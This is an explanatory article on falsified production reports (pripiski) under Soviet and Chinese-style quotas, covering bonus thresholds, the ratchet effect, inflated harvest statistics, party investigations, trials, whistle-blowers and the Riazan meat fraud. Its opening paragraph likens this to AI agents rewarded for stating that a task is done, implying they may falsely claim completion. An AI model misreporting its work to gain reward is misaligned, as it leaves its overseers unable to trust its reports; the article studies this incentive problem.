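# Falsified output reports under production quotas

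## Why a quota with self-reported results invites false reports

Falsified output reporting means claiming more production than took place so that a quota appears fulfilled. It can arise wherever people earn rewards for meeting an output target and also report their own output. The best-known cases come from twentieth-century planned economies, above all the Soviet Union and China. A similar arrangement can arise today when developers train AI agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps) by rewarding them for stating that a task is done.

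A Soviet factory director in the early 1950s might reach the last day of the month with 970 pumps finished against a plan of 1,000, and the other 30 half-assembled. If the director reports 970, the management team loses its monthly bonus and has to explain the shortfall to the ministry. If the director reports 1,000, the team gets the bonus, the ministry is unlikely to send anyone to count the pumps, and the workers can perhaps finish the missing 30 early the next month.

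Those thirty pumps were *pripiski*, or "add-ons", the Russian term for fictional output that a manager adds to a report to make the plan appear fulfilled. The economic historian Mark Harrison notes in *Forging Success* (2010) that everyone in the Soviet economy understood the term. State plans had the force of law, so adding them was a crime.

### How quotas went down and figures came up

In a command economy, the state owns most enterprises and officials tell each one what to produce. In the Soviet Union, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries and local authorities divided them among factories and farms. A farm's procurement quota was the weight or volume of produce it had to deliver to the state at prices the state set. A factory's quota was usually a sum in roubles, calculated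 at fixed accounting prices. Harrison (1998) explains in *Prices, Planners, and Producers* that industry made tens of thousands of different products and planners had no other practical way to add them up.

*The Data* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) describes how enterprises then reported their results back up the same hierarchy. All but the smallest telegraphed their output every month, posted a written report within three days of the month's end and sent a full set of accounts within fifteen. Until 1957 each enterprise reported to two levels of the state statistical service and to its own administrative superior. Ministries, statisticians, planners, the government and the Party could all check one another's addition, so the only figures that escaped direct checking were those the enterprises had entered themselves.

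Officials also had little time to check reports more closely. Each level had ten to fifteen days to process what it received, and as late as 1953 only 3 to 4 percent of statistical workers could use electrical adding and computing machines. Grossman (1960), in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, adds that the statistical authorities found promptness much more convenient to judge than accuracy. Grossman thought the system's greatest defect was perhaps that the same figures were used for both planning and rewards, and that the people who stood to gain or lose by them helped produce them.

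In a market economy, an outsider can learn a good deal about output without asking the producer, because prices rise when goods run short and a firm with nothing to sell runs out of money. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2005) discusses Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets work with little shared information because no participant needs to know everything about the others. Soviet planners needed to know a great deal, but they had removed most of the signals that markets provide. The state fixed prices, guaranteed enterprises a buyer and covered their losses, so a shortfall did not necessarily raise prices or bankrupt the enterprise.

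The centre, meaning the national leadership and its ministries, also could not learn about the problem from newspapers. Western governments stretch figures when they can too, as Nutter and colleagues acknowledge, but opposition parties, private researchers and open debate expose some of it. In the Soviet Union, the state alone collected, processed and published the statistics, and with minor exceptions it allowed no public discussion of them. The leadership wanted the truth for its own use and built separate bodies for auditing, finance and party discipline to get it. Even so, when output fell short, planners could seldom tell whether the cause was idleness, lack of capacity, bad luck or a mistake in the plan.

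### The bonus threshold and the ratchet effect

Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed Soviet émigrés in the 1950s, found that a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Harrison, citing Berliner's work, reports that the loss reached 200 percent in individual cases. A bonus threshold is the level of output, usually 100 percent of the plan, below which the reward falls sharply. The director with 970 pumps would get nothing extra for working through the night to make twenty more, but would get the whole bonus for making thirty more.

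A narrow miss is also easier to hide than a wide one, since fewer goods are missing. Song, a researcher on a 2010 experiment about bonus schemes and cheating, is quoted by the human resources writer Miller as speculating that people feel much worse when they miss a target by a little than when they miss it by a lot.

The economist Jensen (2003) concluded that companies should remove every such step from their pay formulas, because pay that rises in a straight line gives nobody a reason to lie. Soviet experience suggests that this goes too far. Straight-line pay removes the special value of the last percentage point, but it does not help much when people report the figures that determine their own pay. Most Soviet industrial workers earned piece rates, so their pay rose with each unit, and overreporting among them seems to have been widespread. Nutter and colleagues mention a clerk who weighed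 and recorded coal and whose own pay depended on how much he recorded.

Some modern evidence suggests that stronger incentives lead to more fraud. Harrison cites a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Among firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay, 6.6 percent had experienced accounting fraud. The share was 10.5 percent where performance determined up to half of executives' pay and 15.5 percent where it determined more than half. This is only a correlation, and firms can report only the fraud they know about.

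Directors had good reason not to claim 110 percent. Planners tended to treat a high result as proof that a factory could do more and raise its next quota, which is known as the ratchet effect. If our director claims 1,100 pumps this month, next month's plan may well be 1,100, and the factory can still make only 970. The best figure to report was therefore 100 percent or slightly more. Harrison found this pattern in the files of Communist Party investigators. In the 16 fraud cases that record the director's claim, the lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9, even though the state paid generously for overfulfilment. The sample is small and includes only frauds that were discovered, so directors who were never caught may have behaved differently.

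### When a false report pays

Economists since Gary Becker, who published an influential analysis of crime in 1968, have treated offences like this one as a comparison of gains and risks. Let B be the bonus that the false report secures, p the chance that someone exposes it, and F the cost of the penalty to the director. On average the lie pays if

B > p × F

Suppose the bonus is 300 roubles, the chance of detection is 5 percent, and the penalty, counting lost pay and a damaged career, is equivalent to a loss of 3,000 roubles for the director. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 roubles, half the bonus, so the director can expect to gain by lying. That remains true until the chance of detection reaches 300 ÷ 3,000, or 10 percent.

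The formula assumes that the director keeps the bonus even after exposure. If the state takes the money back, the lie stops paying at a detection rate of about 9 percent instead of 10. More importantly, the formula omits the reprimands and unwelcome attention that a director faces for admitting to 97 percent. Suppose that avoiding these is worth another 200 roubles. The false report is then worth 500 roubles in all, and it pays until the detection rate reaches almost 17 percent.

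Lying can also benefit a director who expects to be caught eventually. If the risk of exposure is 5 percent each month, independent of other months, a director who lies every month for a year has a 46 percent chance of being caught at least once, but each lie is still worth more than its expected penalty.

The centre can increase the expected penalty by raising either p or F, and doubling both would quadruple it, but the two probably don't deter equally well. Harrison points to research on crime by Jeffrey Grogger, who found that certainty of punishment deters people more than severity does. Outside a few short and sometimes brutal campaigns, the Soviet authorities detected few frauds and punished them lightly.

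The level of the quota also matters, because a director who produces 103 percent of it has no shortfall to hide. Harrison and Kim (2006), in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, argue that more ambitious plans normally led to more cheating, and that the cheating concealed the shortfalls. Planners therefore cannot tell whether a quota is too high by counting the factories that report missing it.

### Who would notice, and who would speak up

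The chance of detection depends largely on who needs the missing goods. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of an enterprise that claims 100 tons of steel and delivers 70. The state purchaser is immediately 30 tons short, and so are the factories that were going to use the steel. They have their own quotas to meet, so they have good reason to complain. A buyer who needs the goods therefore provides evidence about output that the reporting party does not control. This check requires no inspectors and works best when the missing quantity is large.

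Soviet buyers nevertheless often kept quiet. Goods were scarce, and a customer who reported a supplier could expect worse treatment next time. Nutter and colleagues observe that customers were often happy to get anything at all. A supplier could also promise to deliver the missing goods next month, and the buyer could sign for them in the meantime. This is collusion, meaning that people who know a report is false agree to let it stand. Winning a buyer's silence became harder as the lie grew, which helped to limit the lie's size. By the same reasoning, Nutter and colleagues expected little distortion in industries close to defence and the most in consumer goods, where the final buyer was a household with no influence.

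The director's superior had more authority and access than the customer to check a report, but he also had to answer to someone above him for meeting a plan. Suppose a ministry has ten factories of equal size. Nine have met their quotas exactly and the tenth has reached 97 percent, so the ministry has reached 99.7 percent and missed its own plan. If the tenth director adds thirty pumps to the report to cover the shortfall, both the factory and the ministry succeed on paper. The official responsible for the ministry's results therefore has little reason to send an inspector, who would expose his failure as well as the director's.

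Local party leaders were in the same position because their promotion depended on plans being met in their districts, and Harrison describes them as ready accomplices. Inside the factory, the chief accountant and the party secretary were supposed to act as controls, but they shared in the rewards of a successful plan. So a report could pass through several people on its way to Moscow, none of whom would gain by correcting it. More levels of approval would not have helped if the officials at each level were judged by the same number.

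### Hoarding and useless output

Hoarding by Soviet managers is easy to confuse with false reporting. Directors asked for more materials and workers than they needed, and hid the surplus as insurance against late deliveries or a sudden rise in the quota. This misled planners about how much the factory could produce, but the output it reported might still have been real.

The other was making the wrong things. Nutter and colleagues repeat a story, which they call apocryphal, about a nail factory that made only small nails when its plan set a number and only large ones when the plan set a weight. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, acknowledged the problem itself in his 1965 speech *On Improving Industrial Management*, conceding that targets for gross output did not encourage enterprises to make what the economy and the public needed.

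The difference matters for stopping these practices. An inspector who counts the goods in the warehouse will catch a director who reported thirty pumps that were never made, but will find nothing wrong at the nail factory, where the reported nails all exist. The inspector will find hidden materials only by searching the storerooms.

Some cases fall in between. Factories with quotas in roubles could modify a product and ask planners to approve a higher accounting price for it. Harrison and Kim show that factories did this persistently, whether or not the product was any better. If our director reports only the 970 pumps that exist this month, but persuades the planners that they are an improved model worth 4 percent more, output comes to 100.9 percent of the plan.

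## False reports in Soviet industry and farming under Stalin, 1928–1953

Stalin's government introduced the command system at the end of the 1920s, and managers probably learned to falsify their plan reports soon afterwards. No historian has systematically counted the cases from the 1930s, so nobody can say whether false reporting was more common then or after the war. But party investigators were already using the word *pripiski* in the 1930s. Harrison cites two examples from the files of the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by Communist Party members. One, from July 1934, concerns misappropriation at the Urals-Caspian Fish Trust, and the other, from June 1937, false analyses of pig iron at a metallurgical factory.

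In the same years the centre was inflating a far more important figure, the size of the grain harvest.

### The biological yield

There are two ways to measure a harvest. Officials can estimate how much grain is standing in a field just before the farm cuts it, or they can weigh what reaches the barn after threshing. The estimate of the standing crop, or biological yield, is always higher, because some grain spills, rots, stays in the straw or goes to thieves. From 1933 until after Stalin's death, official Soviet harvest figures started from the standing crop or added losses back to the threshed grain. Nove (1992), in *An Economic History of the USSR 1917-1991*, sets them beside the real harvests:

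| Year | Official harvest (million tons) | Real harvest (million tons) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 89.8 | 68.4 | 31% |
| 1934 | 89.4 | 67.6 | 32% |
| 1935 | 90.1 | 75.0 | 20% |
| 1940 | 119 | 95.6 | 24% |
| 1949 | 124 | 70.2 | 77% |
| 1952 | 130 | 92.2 | 41% |

The inflated figures made good propaganda and helped the state collect grain. Collective farms had to use tractors from state-run Machine Tractor Stations and paid for them in kind, usually with a percentage of the harvest. For example, if the fee was 20 percent and officials assessed the crop at 10 tons, the farm would owe 2 tons. If only 7.5 tons reached the barn, that would be about 27 percent of its actual grain.

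State grain procurements rose from an average of 18.2 million tons a year in 1928–32 to 27.5 million in 1933–37, although the real yield per hectare fell slightly. Inflated harvest figures explain only part of this increase, since officials also demanded more than their own rules allowed. Officials began inflating the figures at the end of a famine that, by Nove's estimate, killed about 7 million people between 1931 and 1933.

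Il’inykh (2022), in *Организация урожайной статистики зерновых культур в Сибири в 1930-е годы*, reconstructs how officials in Siberia produced the grain yield figures. In 1933 inspectors began laying wooden frames one metre square on fields at regular intervals. They cut the ears inside each frame, dried them, rubbed out the grain by hand and weighed it. In West Siberia that year, inspectors used the frames on only about 5 percent of collective farms and for only two crops, although historians have often treated them as the basis of the whole method. Elsewhere, people estimated the yield by eye.

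Most of the offices that handled the harvest estimates raised them. In August 1933 the collective farms of West Siberia expected 7.5 centners per hectare (a centner is 100 kilograms). The tractor stations and village councils estimated 8.3, the district land departments 9.1 and the regional commission 9.9. The central commission in Moscow lowered this to 9.8. Bad weather then damaged the crop, and Robert Eikhe, the region's party leader, asked the head of the government to accept 9.3, mentioning that his own agricultural specialists thought even this was too high. Moscow settled on 9.4, but the threshing data showed a yield of 7.7.

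The farms' August estimate had come closest, although it was probably too low when they made it, since the weather had not yet turned. Farms had good reason to underestimate, because a high yield brought a higher quota, and officials often came back for more once a farm had met it. The leadership suspected peasants of hiding grain, and Il'inykh thinks the suspicion was largely correct.

District officials had reasons both to raise their estimates and to limit them. A high estimate brought a high quota, and meeting it could earn them promotion. But a high quota could also leave the district without food or seed, and they would have to answer for that. Officials who passed on the farms' figures unchanged risked criticism for following the peasants' lead, and those who reduced the figures risked being accused of sabotage. In practice, officials often had to choose between raising the figures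 moderately and raising them a lot.

The central commission allowed far too little for losses, deducting about 10 percent from the standing crop in 1933. Its deputy chairman explained that it could not accept losses from mismanagement or sabotage as normal, so the official harvest was roughly what a well-run farm would have gathered. *Russia's Harvest*, a newspaper article from October 1934, reported that Osinsky, the official responsible for the deduction, had written that in most cases farms threshed 30 to 50 percent less than the biological estimate. For winter wheat in four regions, the estimate after the deduction was 11.8 centners per hectare, while the farms had threshed 7.4. Foreign readers could see that something was wrong. In New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Russia's Harvest in 1933* (1934) observed that bread rationing made no sense in a country that had just brought in its largest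 crop ever.

The centre responded by making the figures less accurate. In 1934 the commission cut its allowance for harvest losses to 3 or 4 percent for fields harvested by combine and 7 or 8 percent for those cut with simpler reapers. In December 1935 the Politburo condemned even this method for lowering the harvest arbitrarily. Statisticians then started from the threshing results and added grain that farms had used without recording it, including stolen grain. From 1939 they also added grain that nobody had used, such as grain that had fallen on the ground. In December 1942 the party and government banned the collection of threshing data from collective farms, claiming that such data distorted the true picture, although they were the best available check on the harvest estimates.

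In October 1952 Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, told a party congress that the country had harvested 8 billion poods of grain, or about 130 million tons, and had solved its grain problem. Less than a year later he had to acknowledge that the country was not producing enough grain. Mills, in *The Formation of the Virgin Lands Policy*, describes a memorandum of January 1954 in which the new party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put the real harvest at 5.6 billion poods. Khrushchev blamed local authorities for raising their estimates. Local authorities in Siberia had certainly done so, but the central government had written the rules for the estimates and expected them to be raised.

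The government abandoned the biological yield after Stalin's death. Zelenin (2012) reports in *N.S. Khrushchev’s Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR* that the statistical office began publishing actual yields in the late 1950s. It also revised the old figures back to 1933.

### Hidden reserves, borrowed output and simple fraud

A factory director who wanted a bonus had to deceive the central authorities. The control commission's investigators often wrote several pages about a single case, so its files show how directors did this. Harrison sorts the cases by how the manager covered the gap between output and plan.

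Some managers covered shortfalls with real goods, made with hidden reserves they kept as insurance. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 by using more equipment than the plan allowed. A building materials factory near Moscow did so in 1953 with extra workers, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land in 1958. If a farm picks 100 tons of cotton from 50 hectares but declares only 40 of them, its yield appears to be 2.5 tons per hectare instead of 2. All the cotton exists, but the yield figure is false, and Soviet law treated this as deception.

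Only five of the commission's cases involved hidden reserves. Harrison suggests that the method usually worked, and its advantage was that no customer had to keep quiet about missing goods. In each case, an insider complained about other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism, and the false accounting came out as well.

Other managers reported goods that they had not yet finished and hoped to catch up in the next period. On 31 August 1943 tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, told Moscow that it had met its August plan in full. It did not finish the August plan until 15 September, which left half the month for September's quota. On the last day of September the factory still had 44 percent of that quota to produce.

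The provincial party leadership knew about the shortfall and helped hide it. The party secretary told the director to finish the September plan by 5 October, which meant making 44 percent of a month's quota in five days. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan. It actually finished the plan on 15 October, and for the first two weeks of October it reported no output to Moscow.

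Between 15 September and 15 October, the factory produced one month's quota. It could keep up with the plan but had no spare capacity to make up the shortfall from August. Unless it raised its output or the quota fell, every later report would also have to be false.

On 6 October the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble. Harrison thinks their complaints probably exposed the fraud.

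Twenty-one of the commission's cases involved this kind of borrowing, including nearly all its wartime cases. None of the 21 were on farms. The practice depended on the buyer being willing to wait for the goods, and a buyer whose own quota suddenly went up had less reason to cover for a late supplier.

A manager with no reserves and no prospect of catching up could report output that did not exist or did not meet the standard. In 1953 the commandant of brick factory no. 5, a forced-labour site near Moscow, counted as output more than a third of a million bricks that nobody had graded or certified. A transport depot invented journeys for its drivers in 1949 and 1950. In 1952 a furniture factory valued its output at provisional prices higher than those planners later confirmed.

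These frauds required different checks. An inspector would find the bricks in the yard but would need the quality certificates to see what was wrong. An invented journey left no goods to count, so the inspector would need other documents, such as fuel records or receipts from the supposed customers.

Local authorities did the same with housing. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. The city had done much the same in the two previous years, and repairs to that housing cost 27 million roubles. In 1959 the city executive shared out a million-rouble bonus for meeting a construction plan that it had illegally reduced and still had not properly completed. Residents protested and the press took up their complaints, but the provincial party leadership defended the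 officials responsible.

Harrison also describes schemes in which farms and state buyers faked deliveries together, which became common only under Khrushchev.

### The frauds in the archives

Harrison assembled two collections of cases. The first contains summaries of 59 criminal trials held in 1946 and 1947. The second contains 101 control commission investigations covering frauds between 1943 and 1962, including all the factory, farm and housing cases above. The commission's investigators rejected 13 of the accusations and considered the other 88 proven.

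| | Trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average number of accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Average loss to the state, in roubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1.7 million (46 cases) |
| Median loss to the state, in roubles | 20,000 | 329,000 |
| Average private gain, in roubles | 80,000 (20 cases) | 171,000 (11 cases) |

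A few enormous frauds raise the average losses, so the medians better represent an ordinary case. The median loss at trial, 20,000 roubles, was nearly three years' pay at the average public-sector wage in 1946, which was about 570 roubles a month. Frauds in the party files lasted between seven and eight months on average.

Officials selected the cases, probably for their seriousness, so they are not evidence that Soviet managers typically invented a quarter of their output. The Russian republic's justice ministry listed 121 trials but described only about a quarter of them, while smaller republics described around three quarters of theirs. Seven republics, all small, sent no reports.

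A case entered the party files only if somebody complained to Moscow and the commission decided to pursue it. In the late 1950s the commission received more than 10,000 petitions of all kinds each year and investigated about 1,000. Its 1961 report also mentions fraud cases that are missing from its files. The archives are therefore much better evidence of how managers cheated and how the state reacted than of how much output was false. Former Soviet officials and managers told Western researchers that small additions were common, while large ones were dangerous and rare.

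The party investigations also tend to come from places closer to Moscow than the trials do. The fifth of the population living nearest to Moscow accounts for half of the investigations but less than a tenth of the trials. The most distant fifth accounts for 7 percent of the investigations and more than a third of the trials.

### The trials of 1946 and 1947

On 16 July 1946 the government issued a secret decree against *pripiski*. It called them a "criminal, anti-state practice" and criticised prosecutors and courts for treating offenders too gently. Harrison found that between October 1946 and January 1947 the courts heard 129 cases against 249 people and convicted 242 of them. Most went to prison, some for the maximum of ten years. The courts sentenced four people to death, with the centre's approval. When a few judges imposed suspended sentences or let offenders work off their punishment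 in their usual jobs, the centre objected and appealed.

The campaign soon faded. The Russian courts never heard more than about 40 cases a month, and the number fell steadily after October. By June 1947 courts across the whole country had held 160 trials. That month the Russian justice minister asked permission to stop sending monthly reports because there was almost nothing to put in them. For comparison, courts sentenced more than 5,000 people for bribery in 1947, and in 1948 they sent more than 300,000 to prison for at least six years under a new law on the theft of state property.

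The minister added that none of the new cases concerned offences committed since the decree. The decree may have frightened some managers into reporting honestly, but any such effect did not last. Cases in the party files peaked again in 1952, the last full year of Stalin's rule.

Harrison used the trial summaries to estimate what made a sentence longer. In simplified form, his model is

sentence = a + b × accused + c × ln(distance) + d × Russia + e × fraud per defendant

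Here *accused* is the number of people on trial, *distance* is the number of kilometres from Moscow, and *Russia* equals 1 for trials in the Russian republic and 0 elsewhere. The last term stands for several measures of the size of the fraud. The regression estimates how much each factor mattered when the others stayed the same.

Each additional defendant in a case lengthened the average sentence by about five months and the longest sentence, which Harrison takes to be the ringleader's, by about a year. The courts were therefore punishing collusion as well as fraud.

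Offenders closer to Moscow received lighter sentences. Each doubling of the distance added about seven months to the average sentence, so a defendant 1,600 kilometres away would have received roughly 14 months more than one 400 kilometres away for the same offence. For ringleaders, being tried inside the Russian republic seems to have mattered more than distance, and those tried there received nearly two years less. Managers near the capital may have had influential friends, or the leadership may have considered them more valuable, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

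The estimates come from only 50 trials for the average sentence and 58 for the longest. The effect of collusion is fairly consistent across versions of the model. The evidence that larger frauds brought longer sentences is much weaker, partly because the summaries state the fraud as a share of the plan in only ten cases.

### Why the party forgave

Most managers belonged to the Communist Party, which had to expel members before they could stand trial and seldom did so. In four out of five cases that the control commission considered proven, the offender received at most a transfer to another post, which could be just as good as the old one. Investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven, even though the average loss was more than ten times as large as in the trials. When they did refer a case, the prosecutor sometimes dropped it because the offender had already changed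 jobs or received a reprimand.

The punishments were also close to random. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud, the number of people involved or the method used, and this remained true throughout the period the files cover, up to 1962.

One reason was that good managers were scarce. During the Great Terror of the late 1930s, the police had arrested large numbers of managers, engineers and planners. Nove describes how the arrests deprived industry of skilled people and made the survivors afraid to make decisions. Harrison argues that Stalin had learned from this how damaging it was to destroy experienced staff.

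A superior who discovered a false report often could not tell whether the director had lied to enrich himself or to protect the enterprise. The rules were so complicated and supplies so unreliable that even loyal directors had to break some rules to get anything done. Sometimes the plan itself was impossible. Correcting it meant admitting that the leadership had made a mistake, so it could be easier for everyone to accept a false report.

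Superiors could also benefit from forgiving subordinates, because holding evidence of a subordinate's wrongdoing made him easier to control. Many superiors had also taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. Local party and government officials made up 19 percent of the people accused in the party investigations but only 5 percent of the defendants at the trials.

### Whistle-blowers

The centre relied heavily on insiders to expose fraud. Some came forward because they believed in Soviet law. Others feared punishment for staying silent, and newcomers to an enterprise might speak up to avoid blame for earlier frauds. In June 1947 the government made it a crime not to report the theft of state property, which suggests that many people preferred to say nothing.

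A whistle-blower who wrote to Moscow usually accused colleagues or immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before anyone there opened the letter. Colleagues who had shared in the bonuses were also unlikely to be sympathetic.

The best figures on retaliation against people who complained come from much later. Harrison (2009), in *Whistleblower or Troublemaker?*, cites Nicholas Lampert's research on 70 cases of all kinds of wrongdoing that national newspapers chose to publicise between 1979 and 1983, often after local officials had ignored the complaint. Of the 80 people accused, 64 were punished, most often with a reprimand, and courts convicted two. Of the 66 people who had complained, 39 suffered retaliation, and 26 of those lost their jobs at least temporarily. People whose letters never appeared in print may have fared worse.

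Harrison also describes a pensioner named Nikolaenko, who lived near a collective farm in southern Uzbekistan. Between 1954 and 1958 he published three newspaper letters about mismanagement and abuses by local officials. In March 1958 the farm's managers had his allotment and orchard ploughed up. The local secret police collected statements that he had threatened to kill people, and in May the ordinary police arrested him on a charge of planning to murder several officials.

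A court threw out the case twice. The prosecutor then sent him to a psychiatric clinic in Tashkent, where the doctors found nothing wrong with him and released him in December. By then his family had lost his pension and his daughter had lost her job on the farm. The farm's chairman had ordered their house demolished, and they had fled the district.

Nikolaenko appealed to the party control commission, which sent an investigator 2,000 miles from Moscow in 1959. On the day he arrived, the district party committee finally condemned Nikolaenko's detention but denied that anyone in particular had persecuted him. The investigator found that many of Nikolaenko's complaints were justified.

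## Khrushchev's meat campaign and the Riazan fraud, 1957–1964

Farms and state buyers began faking deliveries together on a large scale in the late 1950s, when Khrushchev tried to make the Soviet Union match American meat consumption. He launched the drive in May 1957, and in December 1958 the party's Central Committee adopted a campaign to reach the goal by 1965. Harrison notes that this would have required annual meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million.

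Farms had little of the equipment this would take. In Tula, a region south of Moscow, collective farms had mechanised only 14 percent of their milking by the end of 1959, according to *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* (Kometchikov, 2022). That year the region asked for an extra 17.7 million roubles for livestock buildings and other construction on its state farms, and the ministry offered 5 million. The leadership relied instead on public pledges to exceed the plan and on competition between regions.

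Khrushchev chose Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow with about 1.5 million people, to lead the campaign. Aleksei Larionov had been its party leader since 1948, and official figures showed milk yields tripling there between 1953 and 1958. Gorlizki's *Scandal in Riazan* (2013) found that local officials had inflated those milk figures, so Khrushchev chose Riazan partly because of an earlier fraud.

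### The pledge of three plans

Riazan delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958. On 30 December a regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons for 1959, about one and a half times the annual quota, and Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later Vladimir Mylarshchikov, who ran the Central Committee's agricultural department for the Russian republic, arrived in Riazan. He asked for "three plans", or 150,000 tons, and said the request came from Khrushchev. Larionov announced the new pledge on 3 January, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed it six days later.

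Kometchikov concludes that Mylarshchikov forced the figure on Larionov. After the fraud came out, the Central Committee blamed Riazan's leaders alone. Its secret letter to party organisations, which survives in English in the CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter and Accompanying Resolution Concerning the Eradication of Fraud, Deception* (1961), contains no mention of Mylarshchikov's visit.

In February 1959, before Riazan had delivered the meat it had promised, Khrushchev visited the region, praised its pledge and pinned the Order of Lenin to its banner. He gave Tula the same award a few days later, and its party leader called it "a big advance". Tula officials had brought in extra butter from the countryside so that the city would look well supplied during the visit.

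Riazan met its ordinary annual quota almost two months later than it had promised. On 1 October it was still 25,000 tons short of the second plan, but it then reported 26,300 tons in ten days and declared the plan complete. This made a senior statistician in Moscow suspicious, and on 15 October he sent two officials to investigate. Larionov demanded their recall, and the statistical office gave in.

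The next day, Khrushchev received women farm workers from Riazan at the Kremlin and told them that if the region's leaders could see they would fall a little short, they should admit it and the Central Committee would not condemn them. Aristov, who supervised the region from Moscow, later reminded Riazan's party committee of this advice in *Выступление заместителя председателя Бюро ЦК КПСС по РСФСР А.Б. Аристова на пленуме* (1961). But Larionov had vowed at the Kremlin to keep the pledge whatever it took, and Khrushchev had replied that he believed him.

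Larionov then set up a "meat commission" under Vasilii Zenin, a regional party secretary, to take livestock directly from farms and households. Its members telephoned district leaders at four or six in the morning to demand more. Another secretary remembered calls at eleven at night for 600 tons by nine the next morning. Larionov's deputy warned him that slaughtering young and underweight cattle would destroy the region's reserves, but Larionov answered that they had given their word.

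On 16 December 1959 the newspapers announced that Riazan had delivered 150,000 tons. Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of the country's highest honours, and pledged 200,000 tons for 1960.

### How 60,000 tons became 150,000

A Central Committee commission later worked out where the reported meat had come from:

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Produced in Riazan and delivered | about 60,000 |
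| Bought elsewhere and delivered as Riazan's own | 39,500 |
| Livestock counted but left on farms for fattening | 31,200 |
| Deliveries that existed only on paper | 16,800 |

The parts come to slightly less than 150,000 tons, and Gorlizki thinks the commission probably underestimated the paper deliveries.

Riazan's agents legally bought meat and cattle in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow shops, spending 237 million roubles, or about 6,000 roubles a ton. The head of the regional government admitted in May 1960 that the purchases added nothing to the country's food supply.

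Some farms abused a reasonable rule on livestock left on farms. From August 1959, a farm could have a thin animal weighed, count that weight towards the current plan and keep the animal to fatten. Only the weight it gained afterwards was supposed to count the following year. A bullock weighing 200 kilograms in December and 300 the next summer should have added 200 kilograms to the first year's total and 100 to the second. If the farm claimed the full 300 in the second year, the reports would show 500 kilograms of meat from a 300-kilogram animal. The commission found this kind of double counting, as well as reported cattle that did not exist.

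Aristov and Zenin, who both had reason to shift the blame, disagreed about who had allowed it. Aristov said that Riazan had permission to hold back 10,000 tons, and only on state farms. Zenin claimed that Dmitrii Polianskii, then head of the Russian republic's government, had cleared the whole 31,200 tons with Khrushchev.

The official correction was also false. At a closed meeting in December 1960, Polianskii said that Riazan had really produced 60,000 tons and had not completed even a second plan. A month later, Aristov told the region's party committee that the region had met two plans, and he called this heroic. Aristov's account protected Khrushchev, who had celebrated the second plan at the Kremlin.

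### The buy-back and the carousel

Faking a delivery required a buyer who would sign for goods that never arrived. Harrison describes two schemes that gave the buyer something in return, though his clearest examples come from outside Riazan.

In 1960 the western regions of Ukraine had to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east. By 1 November they were 147,000 tons short. The Ukrainian government let them cover the gap with storage certificates, which recorded potatoes as sold although the farms would keep them until spring. On 12 November the leaders of Ovruch district met the local farm managers and issued certificates for 2,000 tons. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton, and any farm that failed to deliver had to repay the retail price of 700 roubles a ton.

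In the spring the farms had no potatoes to send, so they bought back what they had never delivered:

- received for the "sale": 2,000 × 340 = 680,000 roubles
- paid to buy the potatoes back: 2,000 × 700 = 1,400,000 roubles
- loss to the farms: 720,000 roubles

The farms had a receipt showing that they had met their quota, and the procurement office could report that it had bought 2,000 tons of potatoes and sold them at the planned profit. The people who were supposed to eat the potatoes went without. A storage certificate could also cover an honest delay, if the farm delivered in spring. Harrison counts Ovruch as fraud because both sides seem to have expected from the start that the farms would not deliver.

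In a carousel, the goods were real but the state bought them twice. Krasnyi Kholm, a district northwest of Moscow, had to deliver 38.4 tons of dairy products in 1958. In December local officials saw that the district would fall short and told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash. The farms sent people to shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns, where they bought 1.5 tons, about 4 percent of the year's quota. The farms then sold it to the state as new produce.

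The same 1.5 tons therefore appeared in the statistics as 3 tons. The farms lost money because shop prices were higher than procurement prices, and townspeople found less butter in the shops.

Riazan's fictitious deliveries followed the same route as the carousel, but no meat changed hands. A region could release half of its above-plan deliveries for sale to local people. Aristov explained that farms pretended to deliver cattle to the procurement office, which pretended to sell them to the rural cooperatives that ran the village shops. The cooperatives then pretended to sell them back to the farms, which could report delivering them again.

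The false total also allowed Riazan to release more meat for local sale. With a quota of about 50,000 tons and real output of 60,000, it could have released only 5,000 tons. By claiming 150,000 tons, it could release 50,000.

In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, a procurement official in Riazan's Skopin district, described the result in letters to Khrushchev and the party control commission and asked where the meat was. He wrote that within three or four days accountants had exchanged the papers and been to the bank, the farms had fulfilled the plan, and the village shops had recorded sales of more than a million roubles.

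Three farms in the Ukrainian district of Rovno similarly inflated their livestock numbers. According to the CIA translation of the Central Committee's letter, the first farm "sold" 250 non-existent cattle to the second, which "sold" them to the third, which "sold" them back to the first. Each farm recorded 250 more cattle, apparently by counting the purchase and ignoring the sale, so the district gained 750 cattle on paper.

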